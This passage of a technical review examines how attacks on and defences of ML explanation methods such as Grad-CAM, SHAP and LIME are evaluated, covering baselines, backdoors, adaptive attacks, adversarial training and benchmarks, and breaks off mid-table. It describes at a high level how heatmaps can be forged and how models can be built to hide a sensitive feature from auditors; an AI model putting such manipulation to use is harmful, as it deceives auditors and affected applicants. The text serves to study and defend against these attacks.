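A success rate for changed explanations needs a cut-off, which researchers often choose themselves. Noppel instead asked seven people whether forged heatmaps were close to the attacker's target, then chose the cut-off that best matched the majority's judgements. The cut-off was a squared error of 0.084 when the target was a square, 0.141 when it highlighted the right half of the image, and 0.132 when it highlighted the left half. An error of 0.10 would therefore count as a failure for the square and a success for the other two targets.

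The annotators agreed well about the square (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) but less about the left half (0.45). They judged resemblance, so the cut-offs don't show when a heatmap would deceive someone.

### What should the result be compared with?

An attack can appear to succeed even when it has changed nothing. In one of Noppel's experiments, the attacker tried to make a network assign every image to one chosen class out of ten. A tenth of the images already belonged to that class, so the measured success rate was 10 per cent even for unaltered images. In his backdoor experiments, he avoided this problem by leaving out images from the target class. For example, if 400 of 1,000 images end up in the target class and 100 belonged there from the start, the success rate is 300 out of 900, or 33 per cent. Including the original 100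 would raise it to 40 per cent.

An attacker who wants to preserve both the prediction and the explanation can return the original image. Noppel included this case for comparison. With gradient maps, the images his algorithm optimised were slightly further from the target explanation (a distance of 0.004) than the unaltered images (a distance of 0).

A blank heatmap is another useful comparison when the target is small. One of Noppel's targets highlighted only a corner patch the size of the trigger, which covered 16 of 1,024 pixels in his other experiments. If the target has a score of 1 in such a patch and 0 elsewhere, the squared error of a blank heatmap is 16/1,024, or about 0.016. His two backdoor attacks on gradient maps reached errors of 0.017 and 0.010. The first is no better than a blank heatmap's, even though it is close to zero, and Noppel observed from the images that this attack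 failed to produce the small highlight.

An evaluation should report whichever of these baselines could explain its result:

| Baseline | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| the unaltered input | how often the attack "succeeds" before it starts |
| the unaltered input, explained again with a new random seed | how much the explanation method varies by itself |
| random noise with the same size limit as the attack | how much any change to the input would do |
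| the explanation of a different, randomly chosen input | how far apart ordinary explanations are |
| a blank or constant explanation | whether a useless explanation would also score well |

The last row matters most for defences, because constant explanations look perfectly robust. Noppel therefore also measures how much the defended model's explanations of unaltered images differ from the original model's. He calls this distance "fidelity", so a lower fidelity is better here, unlike in most papers.

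### Repeated runs

The loan applicant's explanation can change even if nobody attacks it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a rejected applicant for whom SHAP gave the three main reasons for the rejection as the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A second run on the same model and application gave savings, the current account and credit history instead. The only difference was in the random sampling that SHAP uses to save time.

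They tested four tabular datasets on income, credit and diabetes, with five kinds of model. For each application, they ran the explanation five times, each time with a new background sample of 100 records, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They found widespread disagreement, even when the model was confident in its prediction. The Euclidean distance between the scores was often small when the top three features, or even the first, had changed.

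Hwang and colleagues judged whether a distance was large by comparing it with the distances between randomly generated explanations. For rankings, they started from a shared order and shuffled it by varying amounts. They warn that exceeding this random reference doesn't establish statistical significance or practical harm.

An attack on SHAP has to change explanations more than rerunning SHAP does. If an attack changes the main reason for 40 per cent of applicants, but rerunning SHAP changes it for 35 per cent, the attack has added very little, and reporting only the first figure would exaggerate its effect.

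Repeated runs should cover each source of randomness that could affect the result. Retraining the model can change its explanations as much as resampling does. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally had the larger effect on smaller datasets, and resampling on larger ones. Noppel trained three networks for each of several experiments and reported the mean and standard deviation across them, which is a reasonable minimum when training takes a lot of compute.

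The size of the change in an explanation can vary widely across inputs. In one of Noppel's backdoor experiments with Grad-CAM, the squared error on ordinary images averaged 0.097 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Since a squared error can't be negative, the explanations for most images must have stayed close to the originals while a few moved very far from them. Percentiles describe such results better than an average.

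Computing time is a fair objection to repeated runs. One of the SHAP settings, with 9,000 applications, took about 24 hours on a graphics card, so five runs took five days. But if the time grows in proportion to the number of applications, five runs on 500 of them would take under seven hours, which is usually a better use of the card than one run on all 9,000.

### When the measures barely move

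Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, ran two ordinary attacks on the predictions of an image network. They used 189 ImageNet photographs and three explanation methods. The stronger attack cut the network's accuracy from 89.94 to 45.50 per cent, which means that it classified 86 images correctly instead of 170. The explanations hardly seemed to change:

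| | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union, before | 19.83% | 34.66% | 24.78% |
| Intersection over union, after | 19.46% | 32.75% | 24.63% |
| Root mean square error, before | 36.21% | 37.40% | 43.28% |
| Root mean square error, after | 36.66% | 38.43% | 44.37% |

Nur and Sadat suggest that the two measures may not be sensitive enough. There is good reason to agree, because they compared the explanations from before and after the attack with an outline of the main object in the photograph, drawn by another AI model, rather than with each other. Intersection over union is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together.

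Suppose a dog fills 30 per cent of a photograph and the explanation highlights the most important 15 per cent of the pixels. If the attack moves the highlighted area from the dog's head to its hind legs, both areas are inside the dog's outline, so each has an intersection over union with the dog of 0.15/0.30, or 50 per cent, although the two explanations have no pixels in common. Averaging over images can also hide changes, since a rise on one image can cancel out a fall on another.

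The two measures also rank the three explanation methods differently before any attack. SmoothGrad has the lowest score on both, which makes it the best by error and the worst by intersection over union.

The explanations may still have been fairly stable. Neither attack tried to change them, and a network that mistakes one bird for another might still base its prediction on the bird. A heatmap that stays on the bird would then be accurate and shouldn't be expected to reveal the attack. The published averages can't show whether the explanations changed. Nur and Sadat could find out by directly comparing the two heatmaps for each image, with random noise as a baseline, and by reporting separate results for images whose predicted class changed.

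An insensitive measure can make an attack look less or more successful than it is, depending on the attacker's goal. An attack meant to change the explanation will look like a failure because the measure barely changes, while an attack meant to change the prediction and keep the explanation normal will look like a complete success. Researchers can check a measure's sensitivity beforehand by altering some explanations by hand. In the dog example, moving the highlighted area onto the background would lower the intersection over union from 50 per cent to zero, while moving it from the head to the legs would leave it unchanged. Intersection over union is therefore suitable for attacks that move the highlighted area off an object, but not for attacks that move it from one part of the object to another.

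## How should a defence be tested?

Even with a well-chosen distance measure, an experiment only tests a defence against the attacks it includes. Real attackers may have read the paper describing the defence and adapted their methods to it. Researchers working on defences for predictions underestimated this problem for years.

### Lessons from defences of predictions

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from one conference. Seven of them made the model's gradients useless to an attacker but left the model vulnerable. Standard attacks follow the gradient, so they failed and the models looked robust. Attacks designed to work around this broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

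Carlini and colleagues (2019) advised researchers to use adaptive attacks in their guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the developers had tried to test them adaptively.

AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks from the same year, made careless tests easier to spot. But a fixed set can't include an attack suited to every defence. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, warns that testing with such sets can substantially overestimate robustness.

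Four rules follow from this history:

- Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.
- Design at least one attack for that particular defence.
- Check that the attack itself works. More time or fewer restrictions should never make it less successful.
- Compare the defence with a simple one, and report what it costs when nobody is attacking.

All four apply to explanations, but they are harder to follow. AutoAttack aims only to cause a wrong prediction, and every test input has a correct class. Someone who attacks explanations can aim to change or preserve either the prediction or the explanation, and can choose from countless target explanations. There is usually no correct explanation to compare with, so a defence can look successful because it has made the explanations less informative.

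### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad seems a natural defence, because averaging over noisy copies of the image might remove a manipulation that depends on exact pixel values. Noppel tested it against the backdoors from *Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2023).

For a dual attack designed for ordinary gradient maps, averaging over 50 copies raised the squared error between the explanation and the attacker's target by 0.112. If two maps both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their squared error is 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation, so this rise means that the correlation with the target fell by only 0.056.

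Noppel then designed the backdoor with SmoothGrad in mind. The error fell to 0.011, and the trigger forced the chosen prediction every time. If he had stopped after the first test, he could have reported SmoothGrad as a partial defence.

Adding noise to the image before the model classified it did no better. The model's accuracy on ordinary images began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, but the backdoor's success rate did not fall until 2.5. Noise strong enough to stop the attack would therefore have ruined the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

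Smoothing works better against attackers who can change only the input. Dombrowski and colleagues found that explanations smoothed with SmoothGrad or their own softplus method remained substantially more robust than unsmoothed ones, even when the attacker knew about the smoothing and targeted the smoothed explanation directly. Softplus smoothing also takes much less computation, since it needs one pass through the network and SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

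That attacker added a small amount to each pixel value, but an attacker can also make non-additive changes, such as shifting parts of the image slightly. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *On Smoothed Explanations*, found that smoothed explanations mainly resist additive changes and that combining the two kinds can still manipulate them. A paper on smoothing should therefore report which changes it tested and whether the attacker knew about the defence.

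### Combining several explanation methods

Averaging the scores of several explanation methods helps if the attacker has manipulated only one of them. Suppose four methods all give debt a score of 0.60 and time in job a score of 0.10, and an attacker swaps these scores in one method. The average is then 0.475 for debt and 0.225 for time in job, so the applicant still learns the main reason for the rejection. If the attacker swaps the scores in two methods, both averages are 0.35, and if the attacker swaps them in three, time in job ranks first.

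According to Baniecki and Biecek, the version by Rieger and Hansen resisted an attack on a single method. An adaptive attacker would attack all the methods at once. Noppel tried this with gradient maps, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights the activation maps differently. The numbers are squared errors from the attacker's target, so a low number means the attack worked. Two unrelated maps have an error of about 2.

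| Method that the victim uses | Attack built for gradient maps | Attack built for Grad-CAM | Attack built for Relevance-CAM | Attack built for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient maps | 0.120 | 2.315 | 2.310 | 0.050 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.517 | 0.043 | 0.581 | 0.030 |
| Relevance-CAM | 1.613 | 0.350 | 0.057 | 0.030 |

An attack built for one method mostly failed against the others, although the two CAM methods partly shared a weakness. An attack built for all three methods succeeded against each, and came closer to the target than the specialised attacks.

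In the dual version of this attack, Relevance-CAM's explanations of ordinary images differed from the original model's by 0.649, compared with 0.051 for Grad-CAM. A victim would need a clean copy of the model to notice this.

Noppel objects that a real attacker can't know which method the victim will use and probably can't prepare for all of them. This is a fair argument for choosing methods at random from a large pool. But that protects the victim only if the attacker doesn't know the pool or can't prepare for every method in it. An evaluation should report what happens when the attacker has anticipated one, some and all of the methods.

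The result may also depend on the model. Wang and colleagues observed in their work on smoothed models that smoothness may affect whether an attack on one explanation method carries over to another. A combination that works on one network should therefore be tested again on the next.

### Is the attack strong enough?

A defence can also pass a test because the attack was badly designed. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked a small neural network that detects phishing links, using one attack that takes a single large step and another that takes ten small steps. The ten-step attack should be at least as strong, but the network's average accuracy was higher under it (0.725) than under the single-step attack (0.610). They traced this to the step size. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a feature by at most 0.10, but the limit on changes went up to 0.30, so the ten-step attack could not use its full allowance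 at limits above 0.10.

Giving an attack more steps doesn't always reveal a model's weakness. When Rajhans and Khawarev gave the ZOO attack up to ten times as many steps against XGBoost, the robustness score stayed at 0.920, although Square Attack had already broken the same kind of model. Researchers therefore need to try a different kind of attack as well as a longer one.

Attacks on explanations can also fail because the attacker's two aims compete. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, tried three versions of a dual attack on undefended networks. Each version was meant to both cause a wrong prediction and turn the heatmap into a square.

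| How the attack treats the prediction | Accuracy left | Heatmaps turned into a square |
|---|---|---|
| pushes it away from the correct class | 12.7% | 22.6% |
| pushes it towards a random wrong class | 0.8% | 97.6% |
| pushes it towards the likeliest wrong class | 0.0% | 99.3% |

In the first version of the attack, the reward for a wrong prediction kept growing as the network became more confident in it, which outweighed the goal of changing the heatmap. A researcher who tested a new defence with this version might report that attackers could forge only 23 per cent of explanations, even though the network would have done as well without the defence.

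Forging a heatmap also takes more steps than changing a prediction. The network's accuracy under attack levelled off early, but the heatmap took at least 200 steps to get as close to the square as it could. Attack settings borrowed from research on predictions can use as few as seven steps, which would make explanations look safer than they are.

### Ordinary training against specialised defences

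Hahnemann and colleagues used these stronger attacks to compare nine defences. The full results are in Noppel's thesis. Three of the nine are versions of adversarial training, the standard way to protect predictions. Developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct class of each altered input. In symbols, they look for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

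where δ is a change within the attacker's limit, y is the correct class and L is large when the model gets the class wrong. Nothing in this formula concerns the explanation. The three versions, PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, differ in how they balance accuracy on altered and unaltered inputs.

The other six defences were specialised. Hahnemann and colleagues extended each ordinary version to cover explanations and put an X in front of its name. X-PGD-AT, for example, trains on attacks that may also target the explanation, and adds the penalty

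λ · D(g(f, x′), g(f₀, x)),

where x′ is the altered image, f₀ is the original model and λ sets the weight of the penalty. RAR is similar, but its penalty compares two explanations from the model in training, so a model that always gave the same explanation would satisfy it perfectly. ATEX and CRC train on altered images that are not attacks. CRC changes the pixels at random, while ATEX chooses its changes according to the direction of the gradient.

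The tests used Grad-CAM on small networks trained on CIFAR-10, with three networks per defence. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. Hahnemann and colleagues tuned the attacks on explanations separately for each defended network. They also trained the X versions and RAR on the same type of attack used in the test, which should have given these four defences an advantage.

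| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under explanation-preserving attack | Forged squares, prediction-preserving attack | Forged squares, dual attack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% | – |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 35.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 91 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 31.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 96 |
| MART | 74.6% | 38.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 95 |
| X-PGD-AT | 69.6–77.8% | 36.7% | 99.9% | 0.5% | 607 |
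| X-TRADES | 78.3–88.1% | 31.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 589 |
| X-MART | 70.2–83.6% | 38.2% | 69.2% | 0.0% | 606 |
| RAR | 69.6–87.1% | 34.3% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 612 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 22.2% | 757 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 1.3% | 38.4% | 31.1% | 120 |

(The ranges cover networks trained against different attacks. An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

Ordinary adversarial training almost completely stopped attackers from forging the square, although it included no attacks on explanations. These three rows are needed to judge X-TRADES, which cut forged squares from 99.8 to 0.2 per cent but only matched a method that takes about a sixth of the time. X-TRADES did have a real but much smaller advantage, as it kept more accuracy on unaltered images in most settings.

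The results for explanation-preserving attacks are less encouraging. TRADES classified 79.8 per cent of unaltered images correctly but only 31.2 per cent under attack, so the attacker could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one for roughly half of all images. The heatmaps still stayed close to those of the unaltered images, with an average correlation of 0.89. Stable heatmaps are no help against this attacker, as the conflict between robustness definitions would suggest.

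The results also show that a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. PGD-AT's accuracy was 45.5 per cent under an attack that ignored the explanation. But an attacker who may ignore the explanation can do everything that an explanation-preserving attacker can, so the true figure can't be above 35.0 per cent. The attack was probably weak because it used standard settings from earlier research, while Hahnemann and colleagues tuned the others and ran them for 500 steps.

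#### Attacks that the defender did not expect

X-PGD-AT and RAR failed against the attack they had trained on, which alters images without changing the network's predictions. Hahnemann and colleagues found no settings that fixed this. X-PGD-AT stopped the attack completely when it trained instead on attacks that change only predictions. In these experiments, teaching the network to resist wrong predictions seems to have protected the heatmap as well.

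The choice of training attack also mattered for dual attacks aimed at a square:

| X-PGD-AT trained on | Accuracy under dual attack | Forged squares |
|---|---|---|
| attacks on predictions only | 28% | 0% |
| explanation-preserving attacks | 37% | 0% |
| prediction-preserving attacks aimed at a square | 0% | 100% |
| dual attacks aimed at a square | 26% | 1% |

Training on the expected attack was not the best way to prepare for it. Testing only one pairing of training and attack could therefore lead to almost any conclusion, depending on the pairing.

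The target explanation mattered much less. Hahnemann and colleagues trained networks against dual attacks that highlight the left half of the image and tested them with the right half as the target, and vice versa. Attackers succeeded on at most 1 per cent of images with all four methods they tried (the X versions and RAR).

Researchers need to measure the robustness of both predictions and explanations, because one does not guarantee the other. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) reports that all findings in the literature link the two, but there are now exceptions. When the ZOO attack failed to change XGBoost's predictions, the SHAP scores still changed considerably. Conversely, the explanations of an X-TRADES network trained on prediction-preserving attacks withstood a dual attack, but the network's accuracy fell to 3 per cent.

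Evaluators should also measure changes to predictions and explanations on the same altered inputs. According to Noppel, four earlier papers on adversarial training for explanations, including the one that introduced RAR, used separate attacks for the two. If one attack changes the predictions for 60 of 100 images and another changes the explanations for 60, a single alteration that changes both might work on anywhere from none to 60 of the images.

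#### What the defence costs

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by between 12 and 17 percentage points for the three ordinary versions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If a share a of all images comes from an explanation-preserving attacker, the undefended network's accuracy is 91.9(1 − a) per cent, and that of TRADES is 79.8(1 − a) + 31.2a per cent. TRADES would therefore make fewer mistakes overall only if attackers had altered more than about 28 per cent of the images. A hospital might still choose TRADES even if attacks were rarer, if a mistake caused by an attacker did far more harm than an ordinary one.

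The defence also changes ordinary explanations. For the three ordinary versions, the structural similarity between old and new heatmaps was only 0.50 to 0.58, where 1 means no change. Noppel describes the change as minimal because the squared error was at most 0.047. Comparing the defended network with an undefended one given the same amount of extra training would show how much of the change comes from the training alone.

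A defence can change a network's heatmaps without making them worse, since the defended network may rely on different parts of the image. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a stable heatmap can keep highlighting a misleading region. Researchers should therefore also check whether the heatmap's scores still predict the model's behaviour.

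Time per epoch can be a misleading measure of computing time because methods train for different numbers of epochs. CRC takes 120 seconds per epoch, only slightly longer than ordinary adversarial training, but it ran for 200 epochs and the ordinary versions for 10. In total, CRC took about 6 hours 40 minutes and TRADES about 16 minutes. ATEX also ran for 200 epochs, which would take 42 hours. Part of ATEX's extra time is due to the equipment, since the other methods could prepare their attacks on two graphics cards at once and ATEX could not.

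#### How far do these results reach?

Grad-CAM is one of at least 150 explanation methods, and Hahnemann and colleagues chose it because it is fast and especially vulnerable. RAR, ATEX and CRC had been designed or tested mainly for other methods. The settings for ATEX came from a different network because none had been published for the one tested here. ATEX's poor results here don't show that it fails at its original purpose.

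The images were also only 32 by 32 pixels, and Ghorbani and colleagues found larger images easier to attack. All the attacks used the same basic algorithm, so a different kind of attack might still break ordinary adversarial training. The target square is easy to recognise but would not convince a radiologist, and a more plausible target might be easier to reach.

The results also don't apply to attackers who control the model. A lender who wants to mislead an auditor will not train the model to produce faithful explanations, and a backdoor would need a separate test. Noppel mentions a newer defence against his backdoors, by Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), which replaces the network's normalisation layers. An adaptive test of this defence would use a backdoor whose designer expected that replacement.

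### A minimum test

Anyone who claims that a defence works should be able to fill in this table:

| Test | Minimum | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack | one attack designed to break this particular defence | an attack with more time or fewer restrictions does worse |
| Simple baseline | ordinary adversarial training, or the nearest equivalent | the baseline does as well as the new defence |
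| Attack types | prediction-preserving, explanation-preserving and dual attacks | the paper omits a type that stable explanations would help |
| Unseen aims | one attack type and one target explanation that played no part in training | the defence works only against its training attack |
| Side effects | accuracy and explanations on unaltered inputs | explanations become more alike or stop predicting what the model does |
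| Cost | total training time and time per explanation | the paper gives the time per epoch but not the number of epochs |

The nearest equivalent depends on the threat. For a tool that helps auditors detect fairwashing, it could be the old method of submitting pairs of applications that differ in only one feature.

Thorough testing takes a lot of computing time. Hahnemann and colleagues' experiments involved 435 trained networks and took about 16,320 hours on a graphics card, or roughly 38 hours per network, with most of that time spent tuning the attacks. A paper with a single new defence needs far less. Testing the defence, one baseline and an undefended model against three attack types, with three networks for each combination, requires 27 networks, or about 1,000 hours at the same rate. A team without that much computing time could tune its attacks on fewer images or test fewer networks,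 and report the wider uncertainty. Leaving out the adaptive attack or the baseline would also save time, but the remaining results could then make a useless defence look effective.

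## What do existing benchmarks and official standards provide?

Every team that tests a defence has to train undefended models, tune attacks and choose measures. A shared benchmark could do much of this work once and give every team the same data, attacker and measures. Official standards could also require such tests before a system is sold or used.

### What RobustBench did for predictions

Research on attacks against predictions has had a shared leaderboard, RobustBench, since 2020. Croce and colleagues started it to rank image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It tests every model on the same images with the same limit on changes, for example 8 steps per pixel value on CIFAR-10. Researchers can download many of the ranked models and compare a new defence with the best existing ones without retraining them.

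A high rank can overstate a model's robustness, because a stronger attack might reduce its accuracy further. The leaderboard therefore flags results that may be unreliable and lists lower figures when someone finds them. It also excludes some kinds of defence that AutoAttack tests badly, such as those that rely on randomness.

In 2021, Lorenz and colleagues questioned whether the leaderboard's usual setting is realistic. Simple detectors could spot images altered by AutoAttack almost perfectly, and results on small CIFAR-10 images did not generalise well to larger ones.

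A leaderboard for explanations would have to specify more choices, including the explanation method, the attacker's target and the measure of distance between explanations. It would also need separate rankings for prediction-preserving and explanation-preserving attacks, because a defence against one type can make the other type easier.

### Quantus and OpenXAI

*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) is a free software library for evaluating explanations. The paper reports 27 measures, including nine for faithfulness and four for robustness. Its page on the Python software directory PyPI now lists more than 35 and advises researchers to note which version they used.

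The robustness measures test whether explanations stay stable when the input changes slightly and the model's output stays about the same. This resembles a prediction-preserving attack, except that there is no attacker. The measures don't cover explanation-preserving or dual attacks, because those change the prediction.

Researchers who use Quantus supply their own models, data and explanations, so two teams can use the same measure and get results that aren't comparable. Hedström and colleagues warn that a measure's settings can change which explanation method ranks first. They also write that an evaluation should suit the application and the people it is for, but researchers using the software have to ensure this themselves.

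*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) standardises much more, providing seven real tabular datasets and one synthetic one, two trained models for each, six explanation methods and public leaderboards. The real datasets cover credit, income, reoffending and health. Its measures cover faithfulness, stability and fairness, meaning here whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people. It does not specify an attacker or a reader.

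These are some of its results for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

| | Rank correlation with the true explanation, HELOC credit data (higher is better) | Instability, German Credit (logarithmic scale, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1.000 | −0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 8.87 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 9.59 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 10.01 |
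| Random scores | 0.002 | 12.84 |

The first column compares explanations with the weights of a logistic regression model, which OpenXAI treats as the true explanation. SHAP seems barely better than guessing there, but it measures something different. If an applicant's debt is exactly average, a gradient map can still give debt a high score, because changing the debt would change the prediction. SHAP gives it a score of about zero, because debt doesn't set this applicant apart from the others. A bank that chose its method from this column would unknowingly be choosing which of these two things its explanations measure.

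The second column, which shows the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, is just as easy to misread. SmoothGrad does far worse on it than an ordinary gradient map. In logistic regression, every gradient map is the list of weights multiplied by a single number, so averaging the maps can't change the order of the features. Agarwal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's rankings were perfect or almost perfect. Only the overall size of the scores can have changed, probably because SmoothGrad adds new random noise each time, and an applicant who sees a ranked list of reasons wouldn't notice that change.

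*EXACT* (2024) criticises both toolkits for a different reason, which is that their measures can reward explanations that give high scores to suppressor features. These features are not themselves related to the outcome, but they help a model cancel out noise in other features. EXACT offers datasets in which the relevant features are known, which would help show whether an explanation is correct, but it doesn't test what happens when someone manipulates the explanation.

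### An attack that others have reused

The 2020 experiment by Slack and colleagues, who published their code, is the closest thing to a shared attack test for explanations. Baniecki and Biecek's survey includes five defences against this attack, all tested on at least one of the three datasets used in the original experiment.

Researchers still use it. *SHLIME* (2025), which proposes a defence, reprints the original COMPAS graphs for comparison. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) applies the same idea to three network intrusion datasets. It checks whether a model can hide the feature it relies on from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a related method. It doesn't consider how an attacker would get into the system and replace the model.

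*Rule of Thumb* (2026) tests a new explanation method using exactly the original set-up but a different measure. Slack and colleagues counted how often race or gender appeared among the most important features, whereas *Rule of Thumb* compares the average importance of the sensitive feature, the decoys and the other features. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with those from 2020.

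The models in this test were built to mislead LIME and SHAP, not the new method. A method can therefore do well because nobody has attacked it yet. A shared test of this kind needs to require anyone who enters a new method to attack it as well.

| | What it measures | Data | Attacker | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | accuracy under attack | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | someone who alters images within a fixed limit | none |
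| Quantus | faithfulness, robustness and four other properties | supplied by the researcher | none | left to the researcher |
| OpenXAI | faithfulness, stability, fairness | eight tabular datasets | none | none |
| Test by Slack and colleagues | whether the sensitive feature stays among the top reasons | COMPAS, Communities and Crime, German Credit | an owner who builds a deceptive model | an auditor who uses LIME or SHAP |

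No public benchmark appears to combine several kinds of attack on explanations with a fixed attacker, reader and set of measures.

### Where attacks appear in the VXAI review

Researchers who want to build one have plenty of measures to choose from. The VXAI review by Dembinsky and colleagues sorts its 41 groups of measures in three ways:

- by the quality they test, such as conciseness, fidelity, consistency over repeated runs or computing time
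- by the kind of explanation, such as feature attributions, examples or written reasons
- by how far they interfere with the model, from looking only at the explanation to altering inputs, retraining the model or using specially made data.

Two of the 41 groups cover attacks. One covers altered inputs and has 10 references, and the other covers altered models and has 4. Together they account for about 2.6 per cent of the 548 references, a total that counts a publication once for each group it appears in. By comparison, 119 references compare explanations with a known or human-made answer.

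The group for altered inputs lists prediction-preserving and explanation-preserving attacks but not dual attacks. Neither group's references include the experiment by Slack and colleagues, possibly because the review covers only publications that introduced a measure.

Both groups are classified under "continuity", the requirement that similar cases get similar explanations. The label suits prediction-preserving attacks, but a researcher who used it to choose measures for explanation-preserving attacks could count the attacker's success as a good result.

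The review is therefore more useful as a catalogue than as a standard. It leaves out studies with human participants and doesn't test the measures against each other. Dembinsky and colleagues also found that few measures have a threshold for a good explanation, and that researchers haven't agreed on how to combine measures into one score.

### Can one trust score hide a failure?

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) propose such a combined score in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*. For an input x, the trust score is

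T(x) = αR(x) + βF(x), with α + β = 1.

R is robustness and F is fidelity. Both weights are 0.5 by default.

To measure robustness, they add random noise to the input ten times and compare each new explanation with the original. R is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two sets of scores are the same and rises as they differ. To measure fidelity, they replace the k highest-scoring features with average values and see how much the prediction changes:

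Fₖ(x) = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without its top k features)| / |f(x)|.

(The original adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) F is the average over several values of k.

The paper describes a fidelity near 1 as a sign that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction, but its formula gives a value near 1 when removing them barely changes the prediction. Suppose a model gives an applicant a default risk of 0.80. An accurate explanation ranks debt first, and replacing the debt with an average value lowers the risk to 0.20, so its fidelity is 1 − 0.60/0.80 = 0.25. A false explanation ranks postcode first, and replacing the postcode changes nothing, so its fidelity is 1. If both explanations have a robustness of 0.9, the accurate one gets a trust score of 0.575 and the false one gets 0.95.

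The published results fit the printed formula, so it is probably not just a misprint. The results come from a dataset on malnutrition in Madagascar, with 253 records and 83 features. For LIME on a neural network, the fidelity with three features removed was 0.984. Ralinirina and colleagues conclude that these three features are important to the network, but by their formula, removing them changed the prediction by only about 1.6 per cent.

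Using 1 − F instead of F would match the description. This changes the ranking almost completely:

| | R | F | Published trust score | Score with 1 − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.552 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 0.885 | 0.812 | 0.427 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 | 0.679 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.700 | 0.813 | 0.756 | 0.443 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.729 | 0.465 |
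| XGBoost, LIME | 0.658 | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.518 |

The neural network with LIME falls from second place to last, and XGBoost with SHAP rises from third to first. But XGBoost with SHAP doesn't deserve first place either, because SHAP gave every feature a score of zero for some records. An all-zero explanation that stays all-zero under noise has a perfect robustness of 1. With the average fidelity of 0.62, such an explanation would have a published trust score of 0.81, higher than the 0.729 for the neural network with SHAP.

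Ralinirina and colleagues count finding the blank explanations as a strength of their audit. But they found them because the calculation failed, and after they fixed it, the score no longer showed the problem. They also warn that fidelity means little for overconfident models such as this one, whose fidelity stayed at 0.620 whether they removed 3 features or 82.

The score doesn't involve an attacker, and a deceptive model could do very well on it. Suppose a model rejects people because of their race but is built so that SHAP attributes the rejections to a decoy feature. Replacing the decoy doesn't change the decision, as long as the model still classifies the altered record as a real person's, so the fidelity is 1.

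Correcting the formula would fix this last problem, but the score would still be an average, so an explanation with a robustness of 1 and a fidelity of 0.4 would get the same score as one with 0.7 for both. A single number is convenient for comparing many systems, and Ralinirina and colleagues also publish the two component scores. An auditor should use those, with a minimum for each, and add a check for blank explanations.

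### Five proposals from 2023

Baniecki and Biecek proposed several kinds of shared infrastructure in their survey. Progress since then has been uneven.

Baniecki and Biecek proposed an open software library containing many attacks and defences. Individual teams release their code, but no common library appears to be in general use. Hahnemann and colleagues' comparison of nine defences is the closest to the unified comparison Baniecki and Biecek wanted, although it covers only Grad-CAM on small images.

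Researchers still mostly use real-world datasets made for other purposes, such as COMPAS and German Credit. These are convenient, but they don't record what a loan officer or judge could check.

Baniecki and Biecek also suggested competitions, citing one on explainable credit decisions run by the credit-scoring company FICO. A contest between attackers and defenders would produce adaptive attacks, which fixed benchmarks lack. No such contest on explanations seems to be established.

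Their fourth proposal was a record of harm and near misses caused by explanations in real use, modelled on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. This might be the most useful of the five, because nobody knows how often real attackers manipulate explanations. It would also be the hardest to fill, since people deceived by an explanation usually don't know it.

The last proposal was certification. Researchers have made progress on mathematical certificates for single inputs, such as the one by Anani and colleagues. But certifying a product would require an independent body to examine the whole system, including whether its owner could falsify the explanations.

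### Laws and official standards

None of the main official documents explicitly requires explanations to withstand manipulation:

| Document | Status | Explanations | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
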